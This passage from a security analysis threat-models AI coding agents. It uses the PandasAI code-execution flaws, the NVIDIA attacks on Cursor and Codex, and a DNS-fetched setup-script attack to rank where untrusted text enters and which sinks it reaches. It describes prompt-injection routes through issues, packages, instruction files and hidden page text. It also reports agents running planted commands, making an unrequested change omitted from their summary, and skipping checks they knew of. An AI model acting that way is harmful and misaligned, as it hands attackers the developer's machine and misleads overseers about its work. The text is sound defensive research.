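After tracing the taint to the filter, an analyst has to decide whether the filter reliably removes dangerous code. If it does, the analyst can clear the taint mark before the code reaches the interpreter. The workflow map can't be used to decide this, because it shows where the filter is but not whether it works.

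PandasAI's filter relied on a list of permitted modules, the units in which Python code is packaged. PandasAI's *Custom whitelisted dependencies* page lists seven, including pandas for tables, numpy for numerical work and matplotlib for charts, but not Python's module for operating-system functions. The page also says the permitted libraries are sandboxed so that malicious code cannot run on the server.

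Large libraries import other modules for their own use, and Python code that can use a library can often reach those modules through it. NVIDIA's team used this weakness to call functions from untrusted modules that the trusted libraries had already imported, so the generated program did not need to import a forbidden module itself.

Access to functions is transitive, like the flow relation in Denning's model. PandasAI let generated code use a library without restricting what the code could reach through it, so the code also had access to the library's own imports. To make the list safe, its maintainers would have had to check everything reachable from each permitted module, and check again whenever one of those libraries released a new version.

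The team also used encoding and run-time changes. A Python program can assemble a function's name while it runs, so scanning the code beforehand may not reveal the name. The generated code also ran in the same process as some of the restrictions meant to contain it, so it could alter them.

One of NVIDIA's demonstrations replaces the language model with a stand-in that returns hostile code whatever the user asks, and the code gets past the library's filter. This tests the filter separately from whether an attacker can persuade the model to write hostile code. A model that is harder to persuade would make attacks less frequent but would not fix the filter.

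Developers could also weaken the filter by adding modules to the list. PandasAI warns that it can't contain code from libraries added this way. NCC Group's *Autonomous AI Agents a Hidden Risk in Insecure smolagents CodeAgent Usage* gives a similar warning about Hugging Face's smolagents, which also limits what generated code may import.

NVIDIA concludes that filtering generated code is worth doing as an extra layer but can't be the main control. One broken filter doesn't prove that in general. A better argument is that no checker can correctly predict what every possible Python program will do when it runs, so a filter for unrestricted Python must either reject some harmless programs or accept some harmful ones. A much narrower filter might be sound. For instance, an application could accept only requests to select a column, sort it or add it up, and carry these out with its own code. An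 outsider could still influence which operation runs, but the possible harm would be far smaller. But users would lose the unusual analyses and charts that make it attractive to let a model write Python.

### The disclosure history

NVIDIA's timeline begins on 29 April 2023, when a researcher from outside the company publicly reported the initial issue. Two more flaws followed that August. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39660* (2023) covers code execution through the library's prompt function in versions up to 0.8.0. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39661* (2023) covers code execution in versions up to 0.9.1 through a function named for detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's restrictions through prompting. The maintainers tried to restrict code execution in response to the first of these, but in January 2024 the flaw involving a planted table became public.

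NVIDIA reported additional issues to the maintainers on 27 June 2024, and the maintainers released mitigations on 16 July. In October, NVIDIA brought in the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software makers coordinate the disclosure of flaws. The maintainers confirmed on 20 November that their changes addressed the original demonstration. Five days later, NVIDIA sent an updated demonstration that got around the changes.

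The CVE appeared on 11 February 2025, more than 21 months after the first public report. The CERT Coordination Center listed versions 2.4.3 and earlier as vulnerable. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-12366* (2025) reproduces an assessment in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation. CISA also judged that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact was total. The case therefore shows how much damage a fixed workflow could allow, but not that anyone outside the research community had used the flaw.

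### The safety check and the optional sandbox

The maintainers first responded by adding another check. PandasAI's *Advanced Security Agent* describes a beta feature that uses a language model to try to identify questions that could lead to malicious code. A later edition of the version 2 manual lists three security settings, with the middle one as the default, and warns that the check may flag harmless questions.

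NVIDIA accepts that the feature adds a layer of defence but considers it open to bypass. Taint tracing leads to the same conclusion, because the checking model has to read the attacker's question and its verdict is therefore tainted. The verdict of the topic check, which NVIDIA's attack had already got past, was tainted in the same way. A second model may still catch attacks that the first one misses, but the analyst can't clear the mark on the code because the second model approved it.

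The other response was a sandbox, which PandasAI's *Privacy & Security* describes as an isolated Docker container with no network connection and limited access to files. The maintainers strongly recommend it for public applications and for any that process untrusted input, but developers have to install it separately and switch it on.

NVIDIA rates this approach more highly because it does not depend on recognising hostile code. A malicious program can still run, but it can reach much less. NVIDIA rates the risk as high with no sandbox, medium with Docker, because the container shares a machine with the application, and low when the code runs on a separate machine. Isolation does not block the reply to the user, so if the sandbox holds data that the user shouldn't see, a tainted program can include it in the answer.

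*Remote Code Execution via Default Insecure exec() in CodeExecutor*, by the researcher YLChen-007, reports that version 3 of PandasAI removed the checks on generated code as part of a move to the Docker sandbox, but left the sandbox off by default. An application with the default settings would therefore have had neither control. The researcher demonstrated the flaw on a server built to reproduce the relevant code, and rated it critical. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4998* (2026) gives the flaw 7.3 out of 10, on the same version of the scoring system that produced the earlier 9.8, and notes that the vendor did not respond to the disclosure.

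The path from the question to the interpreter remained through all these changes. An analyst could have found it in April 2023 by following a few arrows, without knowing how to bypass any particular filter. Finding out whether the filter worked took much longer, and NVIDIA had to attack it again after the maintainers patched it.

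## A worked threat model of an assistant that writes, runs and revises code

PandasAI's workflow had six paths, and an analyst could follow the user's question along each one. A coding agent has far too many paths for that, so a security team needs another way to decide which inputs to deal with first. The login bug, from a fictional project, serves as an example. The grades in the final ranking are judgements rather than measurements.

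The project is an open-source web application. Anyone with an account on its hosting site can open an issue (a bug report or request), comment on one or propose a change, but only maintainers can merge changes into the code. One maintainer runs a coding agent in a terminal on a laptop and asks it to fix an issue about failed logins. The agent has the maintainer's permissions and no sandbox. Automatic approval is on, so nobody sees a command before it runs. When the agent finishes, it opens a pull request (a proposed change), which a second maintainer reviews before merging.

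### The steps and the loop

The team begins by writing down what the agent does in a typical run.

```
 1  load instruction files
 2  read the issue
 3  read code              <------+
 4  search documentation          |
 5  edit files                    |
 6  install packages              |
 7  run the tests                 |
 8  read the output               |
 9  finished?  ---- no -----------+
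       |
      yes
       |
10  open a pull request
```

The arrow from step 9 back to step 3 puts the agent at level 3 on NVIDIA's scale, because the model decides whether to repeat the loop. A cap on the number of passes would not bring it down to PandasAI's level 2, because the model can still call any of its tools in any order on each pass. The diagram shows the usual order, but a real run might search the documentation twice or skip the package installation.

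The team also has to decide whom it is defending against. In 2025, IBM Research tested a commercial assistant that fixes reported issues. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attacker from that test. A contributor can read the code and file issues, but only an owner can write to the repository. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) lists a broader range of attacker inputs, including tickets, proposed changes to shared agent files, suggested dependencies and the contents of cloned repositories. In the login example, the team worries mainly about attackers with a contributor's access and anyone who can publish a package or a web page, and it assumes that the maintainers are honest.

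### The sources

For every step that brings in text, the team asks who could have written it. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) treats the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings as trusted. It treats everything from the repository or from command output as untrusted, even instruction files, because any contributor may have changed them. Many maintainers would object that they reviewed those files before merging them. The inventory below therefore lists every source that the paper treats as untrusted, plus web pages and packages, and records whether a person checked each one.

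| Source | Who can write it | Does the agent read it unprompted? | Enters at step | Sinks it reaches before the loop repeats | Person between writer and agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | Maintainers, or an outsider whose change they merge | Yes, in every session | 1 | All | The maintainer who merged it |
| Issue and comments | Anyone with an account | No, the developer names the issue | 2 | All | No one |
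| Code, code comments and README | Maintainers, or an outsider whose change they merge | Yes, the model picks the files | 3 | All | The maintainer who merged it |
| Web documentation | Anyone who can publish a page | Yes, the model picks the pages | 4 | All | No one |
| Packages | Anyone who can publish on the public registry | Yes, if the project or the fix needs them | 6 | All, because their code runs | No one |
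| Test output | Whoever wrote the code or data behind it | Yes, after every test run | 8 | Publishing code | No one |

"No one" belongs in that row even though the developer chose the issue, because the developer may not see everything in it. The team behind the assistant that IBM tested told IBM that users who started it by tagging an issue were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent." But Eykholt and colleagues could put instructions in an issue that its web page did not display and the assistant read in the raw text. An owner could study the page carefully and still approve those hidden instructions. The assistant also gave the issue a lot of weight, often treating the report as correct when an error trace in it didn't match the code.

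Test output is easy to overlook as an attack route because it comes from the developer's own machine. Bouras and colleagues describe a test file, planted by a contributor or brought in by a compromised dependency, that prints an official-looking notice about a changed signing key. An agent that acts on the notice replaces the real key in the source code with one the attacker knows. The attacker could then forge login tokens. The edit would look like part of an ordinary repair because the agent was already working on the login code.

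### The sinks

The team then lists the actions an outsider might want to influence, and the person, if any, who would see each one first.

| Sink | What an outsider could do with it | Who checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Run programs with the developer's permissions | No one |
| Package installation | Run the package's install script, or leave a harmful dependency in the project | No one before the script runs |
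| Network | Send private data out, or fetch more code | No one |
| Configuration files | Change how later sessions or the developer's other tools behave | No one, unless the file is part of the pull request |
| Secrets | Read passwords and access tokens | No one |
| Publishing code | Put code into the shared repository | The reviewer before a merge, no one before the automated build |

An attack can persist through changes to configuration files. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that some of these files define hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain events, often outside any sandbox. If the agent commits a harmful hook to the repository, it can affect everyone who clones the project. The guidance identifies unrestricted network access, writes outside the project folder and writes to configuration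 files as the routes to the most serious attacks.

The six sinks overlap, and a shell command can reach the other five. Bouras and colleagues sort an agent's actions into reading, writing and executing, and call executing the broadest because an unrestricted command can contact the network, read secrets, install packages and rewrite the project's history. The team should also look for runs that can both read secrets and send data out.

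The shell stays on the list even without the shell tool if the agent can still run the tests. A test runner executes code from the project, so an agent that can edit a test file and then start the tests can run any program, even if "run the tests" is the only command the harness allows. The harness would receive the same harmless-looking command each time. NVIDIA points out that once a command has started another program, the harness cannot monitor what that program does.

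### Checking the map for omissions

A team drawing its own workflow tends to include what it can see in the terminal, so it can compare its drawing with an independent list from Jha and colleagues. They divide this kind of system into six components: the language interface, the part that assembles the context, the model, the tools, the stage that runs and checks code, and the deployment environment. They also identify five trust boundaries, which the team can go through one at a time.

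**Between the human and the agent**, requests and approvals go one way and the agent's reports go the other, but the draft map shows only the request. The agent's summary of its work is also tainted, so the reviewer should not rely on it. OWASP warns that the most common failure in reviewing an agent's work is focusing on the requested change and missing edits to other files.

The draft treats the agent and its model as one box, so it omits the boundary between them. In the example, the model runs on another company's servers, and every call sends that company the whole context. If the agent has opened a file containing a password, the company receives the password too, even if no attacker is involved.

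**Between the agent and its tools**, the team finds a source it had missed. The documentation search at step 4 uses an MCP server run by an outside company. Whoever controls that server can use its tool descriptions to put text into every session.

The draft stops too early **between the laptop and the cloud**. Step 10 pushes the agent's code to the hosting site, which starts an automated build before any reviewer has looked at it. The build system has access to the organisation's secrets and follows instructions in files that the agent may have edited. Automated review agents might also read the pull request, and OWASP notes that they often have access to the organisation's secrets too.

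The last boundary lies **between the agent and the wider software ecosystem**. The draft already covers packages, but the team assumed an attacker would have to persuade the agent to choose a harmful one. Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, so an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and wait for an agent to install it, without planting any text for the agent to read. Jha and colleagues cite measurements by Spracklen and colleagues, who found that, on average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open-source models did not exist. The measurements date from 2024, so current models may do better.

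Reviewing the components reveals one more source, the memory of earlier sessions. The component that assembles the context doesn't always keep such a memory, but in this agent it does. An outsider can write to the memory only by successfully attacking an earlier session.

Other lists can include details that this one is too general to cover. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) mentions file names, which enter the context when the agent lists a folder, before it opens any files. It also includes messages from connected chat services and skills, which are reusable sets of instructions that developers download to improve their agents. Lynch and Harang's incomplete diagram of inputs and outputs includes the display on the user's screen, because a chat window that loads an image from a web address can send data out through that address. The terminal in this example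 doesn't load images, so the team notes the point but doesn't pursue it.

Tool descriptions and memory bring the inventory to eight sources. The team can reduce it to seven by combining repository code with test output, because an outsider usually has to plant text in the code, the test data or a package to get it into the output. This would not hold if the tests printed data from a live service.

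### Two passes with a single taint mark

NVIDIA's taint rule treats the whole run as tainted once untrusted data enters it. The team can try the rule on paper, starting with the generous assumption that the tool descriptions and everything the maintainers have merged can be trusted.

On the first pass, the agent loads the instruction files and the run stays clean. The agent then reads the issue, which anyone could have written, and the run becomes tainted. It stays tainted as the agent reads code, searches the documentation, edits the login file, installs a package, runs the tests and reads the output.

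On the second pass, the agent opens the login file again. The file was clean on the first pass, but the agent has since edited it under the influence of the issue, so it is now tainted too. The test output came too late on the first pass to affect anything except the pull request, but now it can affect an edit, a package installation and a shell command.

Leaving out the decision at step 9, the two passes and the pull request come to 15 steps. Thirteen of them begin with the mark on, including every edit, installation, test run and publication. If reach(s) stands for the set of sinks that source s can influence, the second pass gives

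reach(issue) = reach(web page) = reach(package) = reach(test output) = all six sinks.

The instruction files and the code also reach all six, and they were exempt from the mark only because the team chose to trust them. Under the stricter division by Bouras and colleagues, the instruction files would set the mark at step 1, before the model had chosen anything.

The mark is correct, since any of these sources could influence any of these actions, and a harness can use it to require approval. But it doesn't help the team decide which source to deal with first, because it is the same for all of them.

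Designers of agent systems have run into the same problem at run time. According to *AgentKernel* (2026), applying one label to a whole session misses nothing but makes an agent's memory unusable, because one excerpt from an untrusted web page taints everything the session stored. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) uses "label creep" for what Schwartz and colleagues call taint spread. Finer labels, as in FIDES and NeuroTaint, can reduce it, but a team drawing its first map needs a ranking that works without them.

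### A rule for ranking the sources

The team grades each source on three points:

- **Worst sink reached unreviewed:** the most harmful action the source can influence before a person sees it.
- **Ease of writing:** easy if any outsider can write the text at will, and hard if they need a merged change, control of somebody else's system or an earlier successful attack.
- **Likelihood of being read:** always if the harness or the task brings the text in on every run, and sometimes if the model has to come across it.

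The threat model sorts the sources by the worst sink each can reach, then by how easily an attacker can write to them, then by how likely the assistant is to read them. Possible harm comes first because text that is easy to write and likely to be read does little damage if it can't reach a serious sink. Ease of writing comes second because it determines how many people could attempt the attack.

The team can guess the likelihood of reading from the map, but one set of measurements helps. Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, planted an instruction to run a marked script in 100 open-source repositories and asked an agent to explain each codebase. They separated two quantities that most tests combine. Reachability R is the share of sessions in which the agent opened the planted file, and compliance C is the share of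 those sessions in which it then ran the script. The success rate of the attack is their product:

success rate = R × C.

R was 1 for an instruction file, because the harness loaded it automatically. The agent opened the main README in 86% to 92% of sessions, depending on how modular the code was. It opened source files two folders deep in 86% of sessions, but deeper ones less often. As a result, the success rate fell from 38% at two folders deep to 24% at three and 8.5% at four, where compliance also dropped.

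These numbers come from one open model, gpt-oss-120b, in one harness. The task also encouraged the agent to look around. An agent fixing a login bug might skip the README and go straight to the login code, however deeply nested it is. Agents in other setups should still always see the text that the harness or the task gives them, and see other text only some of the time.

The ranking leaves out compliance. In the README test, compliance fell from 47.6% in the least modular projects to 30.6% in the most modular, so a team can't assume a figure measured elsewhere holds for its own code. An attacker can also raise compliance by trying again. Eykholt and colleagues found that an outsider could practise on their own repository before attacking the real target, helped by the detailed comments the assistant posted even when an attack failed.

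The grades produce the following order.

| Rank | Source | Worst sink reached unreviewed | Ease of writing | Likelihood of being read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Issue and comments | Shell | Easy | Always |
| 2 | Packages new to the project | Shell | Easy | Sometimes |
| 3 | Web documentation | Shell | Easy | Sometimes |
| 4 | Repository code and test output | Shell | Hard | Always |
| 5= | Instruction files | Shell | Hard | Always |
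| 5= | Agent memory | Shell | Hard | Always |
| 5= | Tool descriptions | Shell | Hard | Always |

The team breaks two ties by asking whether an attack works only if the model follows an instruction. A package can run code when the agent installs it, and a harmful test runs with the other tests, so neither needs the model to follow an instruction. An attack through a web page does, so the team puts packages above documentation. The row for packages covers only new ones. An existing dependency is harder to tamper with, but the project needs it every time, so it would belong further down with the repository code.

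The issue comes first under any sensible rule, because no other source has a higher grade on any of the three points. The rest of the order is less certain. A team that gave more weight to how likely the assistant is to read a source than to who can write to it would move the instruction files, memory and tool descriptions above web documentation. That would be defensible, because these sources can influence every session the developer runs, whereas a web page may never turn up in a search. The rule can also mislead when the sinks differ, since it would rank a source that hardly anyone can write to above one that anyone can write to but that leads to slightly less harm.

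The sinks column is the same in every row, which is the saturation problem again. It can distinguish between sources only if the team changes the workflow so that one of them no longer reaches the shell.

The ranking depends on the task. If the developer asks the same agent to test a stranger's pull request, the branch may contain its own instruction files, code and tests, which no maintainer has merged. The stranger could easily write all of these, and the agent would be certain to read or run them, so they would join the issue at the top of the ranking. The Cursor test in the next section starts from a request like this.

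### Moving the issue into a separate process

NVIDIA says teams usually can't rearrange a level 3 workflow to keep untrusted data away from sensitive tools. But they can sometimes take one step out of the loop. Here the team gives step 2 to a separate process, the reader. The harness fetches the issue and passes it to a model with no shell, network access, secrets or shared memory. The model fills in four fields, and the main agent receives only these fields and the developer's request.

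```
kind        one of  4    crash, wrong result, slow response, unknown
component   one of 12    the project's own list, including "login"
error       one of 20    the project's own list, including "unknown"
release     one of 10    the project's published versions
```

Ordinary code checks each answer against its list and rejects any that aren't on it. The reader is at level 0 on NVIDIA's scale, and the main agent stays at level 3.

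Strictly speaking, the fields are still tainted, because an outsider's text determined them. The team can clear the mark only by checking that every possible message is safe for the main agent to read. There are 4 × 12 × 20 × 10 = 9,600 possible messages, or about 13 bits of information. The team wrote every word that can appear in them, so the outsider can choose among the messages but can't write new ones. The same kind of implicit flow remained when the printing program ran a fixed command for visitors who typed "monthly".

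*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a general version of this arrangement, the dual LLM pattern, which it credits to Simon Willison. A privileged model plans the work and uses the tools, and a quarantined model without tools processes untrusted text. When the paper applies the pattern to a software engineering agent, the quarantined model turns third-party documentation into a formal description of the available functions, with limits such as 30 characters for a function's name. According to the paper, planted instructions would be unlikely to survive this formatting if the requirements are strict enough.

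A length limit leaves much more room than a fixed list. There are about 63³⁰ (roughly 10⁵⁴) possible names of 30 letters, digits and underscores, and some of them could be readable instructions. A documentation reader can't avoid this risk completely because it has to pass on names the team has never seen, but an issue reader can, as long as nobody adds a free-text summary, a suggested command, a web address or a package name.

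Developers sometimes tell an agent to apply only fixes that a maintainer has recommended, and all the coding agents tested in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) generally worked this way when they read an issue. But text in a stranger's comment can mislead the model about where one comment ends and another begins, so the model may attribute the stranger's advice to a maintainer. If the team wants a fifth field for the author's role, the harness should copy it from the hosting site's record rather than have the reader infer it.

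Dividing the work into two stages isn't enough by itself. The assistant IBM tested also had two stages, one that read the issue and located the fault and another that wrote the fix. But it had a terminal tool that a planted issue could exploit, and the first stage passed its findings to the second as free text. Eykholt and colleagues influenced the proposed fix and ran their own commands on the company's servers, from which they could reach copies of other customers' repositories.

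With the reader in place, the team repeats the grading. Only the issue changes.

| New rank | Source | Worst sink reached unreviewed | Old rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Packages new to the project | Shell | 2 |
| 2 | Web documentation | Shell | 3 |
| 3 | Repository code and test output | Shell | 4 |
| 4= | Instruction files | Shell | 5= |
| 4= | Agent memory | Shell | 5= |
| 4= | Tool descriptions | Shell | 5= |
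| 7 | Issue and comments | None, apart from the choice of what to work on | 1 |

The issue is still as easy to write and as certain to be read, but it now ranks last because its text no longer reaches the main agent. A single taint mark would barely reflect this improvement. Under the generous assumption, the mark is now set at step 4, when the agent searches the documentation, instead of at step 2, but every edit, installation and test run would still begin with it set.

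The new position holds only if the issue cannot reach the main agent another way. The agent could find the issue's page through a web search or fetch it with a shell command, so the harness has to block both. If the developer later asks the agent to respond to reviewers, it may also read strangers' comments on the pull request, so these should go through a reader too.

An outsider can also use the fields to steer the main agent towards text planted elsewhere in the project. In the test by Day and colleagues, the agent opened files deep in the project least often. Someone who had planted text in a neglected component could file an issue that leads the reader to select that component. The main agent would then look there and could read the planted text.

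The redesign also makes the agent less useful. A good bug report may contain an error trace, the exact steps that cause the failure and perhaps a correct diagnosis, all of which the fields discard. The main agent would receive only a report that some users of a certain release get a wrong result from the login component, and would have to reproduce the fault by itself. That information may be enough for a simple bug.

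For a harder one, the developer could read the issue and describe the problem in the request. The developer should type the description rather than paste it, because copied text may include instructions hidden on the page. The agent would then be working from the words of someone it is supposed to obey, although the developer could still believe a false diagnosis in the issue and pass it on.

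## The Cursor test with pull requests and packages from strangers

In August 2025 NVIDIA's red team demonstrated two attacks that an outsider could attempt with an ordinary account on a code-hosting site. The team invented a Python data-analysis library called PyCronos as the target and tried to run a program on the machine of any developer who worked on it with an agent. Cursor refused the attack that used an issue but carried out the one that used a pull request.

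### Why Cursor read strangers' text

Cursor's system prompt, the standing instructions its maker puts at the start of the context, made the agent more likely to open text written by strangers. In the rules on tools that NVIDIA quotes, the maker told the model that it could read as many files as it needed and that pull requests and issues were useful for understanding large changes. The maker also told it to "strongly prefer" pull requests to the project history it could read from the terminal, and to favour newer items because older ones may be out of date.

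A new member of a programming team might get the same advice. But on a public project, it directs the agent to text that anyone can write, and the preference for newer items helps an attacker who has just posted one. A team mapping its own project could easily miss the instruction because it comes with the product and isn't in any project file.

The developer's requests in the two attacks explicitly mentioned open issues and pull requests, so the demonstration doesn't show how often Cursor would have read them without being asked.

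### The issue and the pull request

The issue reported a fault in PyCronos's support for Windows, which did not exist, and gave a command that supposedly reproduced it. The command downloaded and ran the attacker's program. NVIDIA first tried this on the demonstration release of Anthropic's computer-use agent, which operates a computer by looking at screenshots. When asked to help resolve open issues, the agent found the issue, read the command from the screen and ran it. Anthropic had released the agent with a warning about prompt injection and advice to use it only in an isolated environment.

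Cursor read the same issue as text, warned the user about the command and refused to continue. NVIDIA concluded that Cursor had guardrails checking issues for harmful commands, but the refusal could also have come from the model's training. The two products differed in their models, their harnesses and the form in which they received the issue, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

For the second attack, NVIDIA moved the download out of the text the model would read. It created a package that appeared to add Windows support and put the harmful command in the package's setup file. A pull request then added the package to PyCronos's list of dependencies. When a user asked Cursor to review open pull requests, it switched to a branch with the proposed changes. It then installed the listed packages to test the changes, and the installation ran the attacker's code.

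| | Issue | Pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Text of an issue that anyone could open | A changed dependency list, and the package it named |
| Steps | The agent opens the issue and takes a command from it | The agent checks out the change and prepares to test it |
| Sink | Shell | Package installation, which starts the package's own code |
| Result | Anthropic's agent ran the command, Cursor refused | Cursor installed the package and the attacker gained control of the machine |

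The pull request didn't need to contain any unusual instructions for the model, since testing a new dependency normally involves installing it. The attack required auto-run, Cursor's version of automatic approval. With auto-run off, the developer would have had to approve the installation, but the command shown would have been routine.

NVIDIA did not report a success rate for either attack. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how the developer's request affected attack success against a later agent, Codex running GPT-5.4. They planted code in 20 real repositories and counted an attack as successful if a secret reached their test server. Across 1,920 runs, the success rate was 45.5% when the developer asked the agent to run the tests, 24.9% for installing and building the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug.

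The planted code was in a test file for three of these tasks, so its location doesn't explain the gap between running tests and fixing bugs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent fixing a bug inspects and edits code more selectively and is less likely to run the poisoned file. The login project's maintainer would therefore probably take a larger risk by asking an agent to test a stranger's pull request than by asking it to fix a bug. For the installation task, the planted code was in a configuration file, which makes that task harder to compare with the others.

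### Package installation as a sink and a source

The login project's threat model lists packages as a source and package installation as a sink, and the PyCronos attack connects the two.

```
pull request   →  agent prepares a test  →  installation
package code   →  installation           →  shell, network, secrets
```

Installation is a sink on the first line, because an outsider influences which package the agent installs, and a source on the second, because it brings in code the outsider wrote. Even if a reviewer removed the package before merging, its code would already have run with the developer's permissions. A team that ended its trace at the first sink might miss this and conclude that the worst outcome was a bad dependency in the project.

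The package's code could run without entering the model's context, so a filter that checks the model's input for planted instructions would miss it. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, treats malicious packages as a separate route for this reason.

According to pip's *Secure installs*, pip, the standard Python installer, by default runs arbitrary code from the packages it installs. A developer can tell it to refuse source distributions, which are packages that pip has to build and that can run code during the build. This setting would have blocked the setup file that NVIDIA used. pip can also check each download against a hash, a fingerprint recorded in the dependency list, but this would not help if the attacker wrote the list, because they could include the correct hash for their own package.

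A package that runs no code during installation can still do harm when a program imports it, as the malicious package in *LivePI* does. An agent testing a pull request is likely to import the new package soon after installing it, so a team that blocks code during installation has to treat the test run as the next sink on the same path.

### What Cursor's refusal showed

Cursor's refusal was evidence only of how it handled the text of one issue. NVIDIA just had to use a different route to get the result Cursor had refused to produce.

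In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) found a similar pattern in later products. They altered ordinary setup files in sample Python projects, then asked nine combinations of harness (Claude Code, Cursor, Codex or Copilot) and model to install the dependencies. The agents reliably caught obvious misspellings of package names, but almost always missed attacks that sent them to an untrusted package server. An agent that refuses a suspicious name may therefore still install an attacker's package with a familiar name from an untrusted server.

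Detection also depended on the harness. When the untrusted server was on the local machine, changing only the harness reduced detection from 10 out of 10 runs to 9 out of 30. When the server was at an external web address, the same change raised detection from 0 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. A team can't assume that a model that refuses an attack in one product will refuse it in another, or will refuse a slightly different attack in the same product.

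An agent may also know about a risk and still not check for it. In one case, an agent installed a misspelled package without comment. When Bagmar and Saraf later asked whether it had verified the package, it described in full the checks it had skipped. Security instructions helped only with the kind of problem they named. Zhu and colleagues found that such instructions produced more warnings but no clear reduction in successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run.

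When the agent refuses a command in a test, the team should record the refusal on the workflow map beside the route tested and keep other routes to the same effect marked as open. In the login project, if the agent refuses a command from an issue, the team should still keep packages on the list of dangerous sources.

### Harmful content from outside the repository

In June 2026, Hall and Engelbrecht of 0DIN, Mozilla's security research network, demonstrated an attack in which the final harmful command was never in the repository (*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, 2026). They asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The project's setup notes looked normal, but its program was designed to stop with an error until the user ran an initialisation step.

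```
setup notes     →  agent installs the requirements and tries the program
error message   →  agent runs the initialisation step
setup script    →  fetches text from a record the attacker controls
fetched text    →  shell
```

The record was in the domain name system (DNS), the public directory that computers use to look up internet addresses. Its entries can also hold short text. The setup script fetched the attacker's entry and ran the text as a command, which gave the attacker control of a shell under the developer's account. The terminal showed only two ordinary setup messages.

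The repository contained the line that fetched outside text and passed it to the shell, and a reviewer or an agent could have read it there. Hall and Engelbrecht say the repository contained no malicious code, and Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* repeats the claim, but it is true only of the command that opened the connection. Hall and Engelbrecht do not report the number of attempts or Claude Code's permission settings, so their account shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

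A trace limited to repository files would miss the DNS record as a source. The attacker can change the record without making a commit, so the same files could run a different command after a team has approved the repository. In the PyCronos attack, the package's code was also outside the target repository, so a reviewer of the pull request would have seen only a new name in the dependency list.

The team can find the path without knowing what the record contains. The setup script has the same flaw as the printing program in the first section, except that the text comes from the network instead of a web form. If the analyst counts every network response as a source, the trace shows tainted data going straight to a shell. For a package, the analyst would have to continue the trace into the package's files and anything they download.

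Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show users what a setup command will run, including the scripts it calls and any content they fetch. A preview of fetched text protects the user only if the harness runs that exact copy. If the script fetches the text again, the attacker can supply different text.

### Changes since the 2025 test

Cursor has since added a sandbox for running commands. *Agent Sandboxing* announced it for macOS in version 2.0, partly because users were automatically approving broad categories of commands, which gave agents more permissions than intended. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) describes its extension to Linux and Windows. By February, a third of requests on supported platforms ran with the sandbox. Cursor said that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, which measures convenience rather than resistance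 to attack.

Auto-review has been Cursor's recommended default mode since May 2026. Cursor's *Run Modes* explains that commands on the user's approved list run immediately, others run in the sandbox where possible, and a separate model assesses the rest. That model can read a script before deciding whether to allow it, so it might catch a setup script like the one in 0DIN's test. But the attacker wrote the script, so the model's verdict is tainted, as it was with PandasAI's safety check. In July, Cursor's documentation stated that Auto-review "is not a security boundary".

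The PyCronos installation could still run under these settings, because the sandbox's default network list includes the main Python package registry and GitHub. The attacker's code would have less access than in 2025, and a connection to a server outside the list would normally fail. But by default, sandboxed commands can read files outside the project. On 1 October 2026, Cursor added an option to restrict this. NVIDIA aimed its attack at Windows developers, and on Windows the sandbox works only through WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, calls on platforms without the sandbox go to the reviewing model. A user can also choose Run Everything, which uses neither the sandbox nor the reviewing model.

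Other products have sandboxes too. OpenAI says the default for local work in Codex lets the agent edit files and run routine commands within the project folder. The code editor Zed now blocks its agent's terminal from the network by default, and the agent has to ask the user for wider access. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the operating-system sandboxes that Claude Code uses on macOS and Linux.

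Some package managers have changed their defaults as well. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that version 12 of npm, the main JavaScript package manager, no longer runs dependencies' install scripts unless the developer allows them. It also requires permission to install packages directly from Git repositories or web addresses. But GitHub tells developers to save the list of allowed scripts in the project's `package.json` file, which also lists its dependencies. A stranger's pull request could change both, so a team should review the permissions before an agent installs anything from the pull request's branch.

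## The Codex test with instruction files changed by a dependency

A package that has run on a machine can leave text there for the agent to read later. An obvious place is an instruction file, a project file such as AGENTS.md that the agent loads as guidance. NVIDIA's red team tested this against the cloud version of Codex, reported it to OpenAI in July 2025 and published the test in April 2026. A library wrote the instruction file during the build. The agent then made a change that nobody had requested, and the change was missing from the summary of its work.

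### Why agents follow instruction files

Teams use instruction files to give an agent the information a new colleague would need, such as how to run the tests, how the code is organised and which style to follow. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* explains that Codex reads these files before it does any work, starting with one in its own settings folder that applies to every project on the machine. It then checks each folder from the project's root down to the one the developer is working in. Guidance from the nearest folder comes last and overrides the rest.

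Copilot's coding agent also reads AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025). One planted file could therefore influence agents from several companies.

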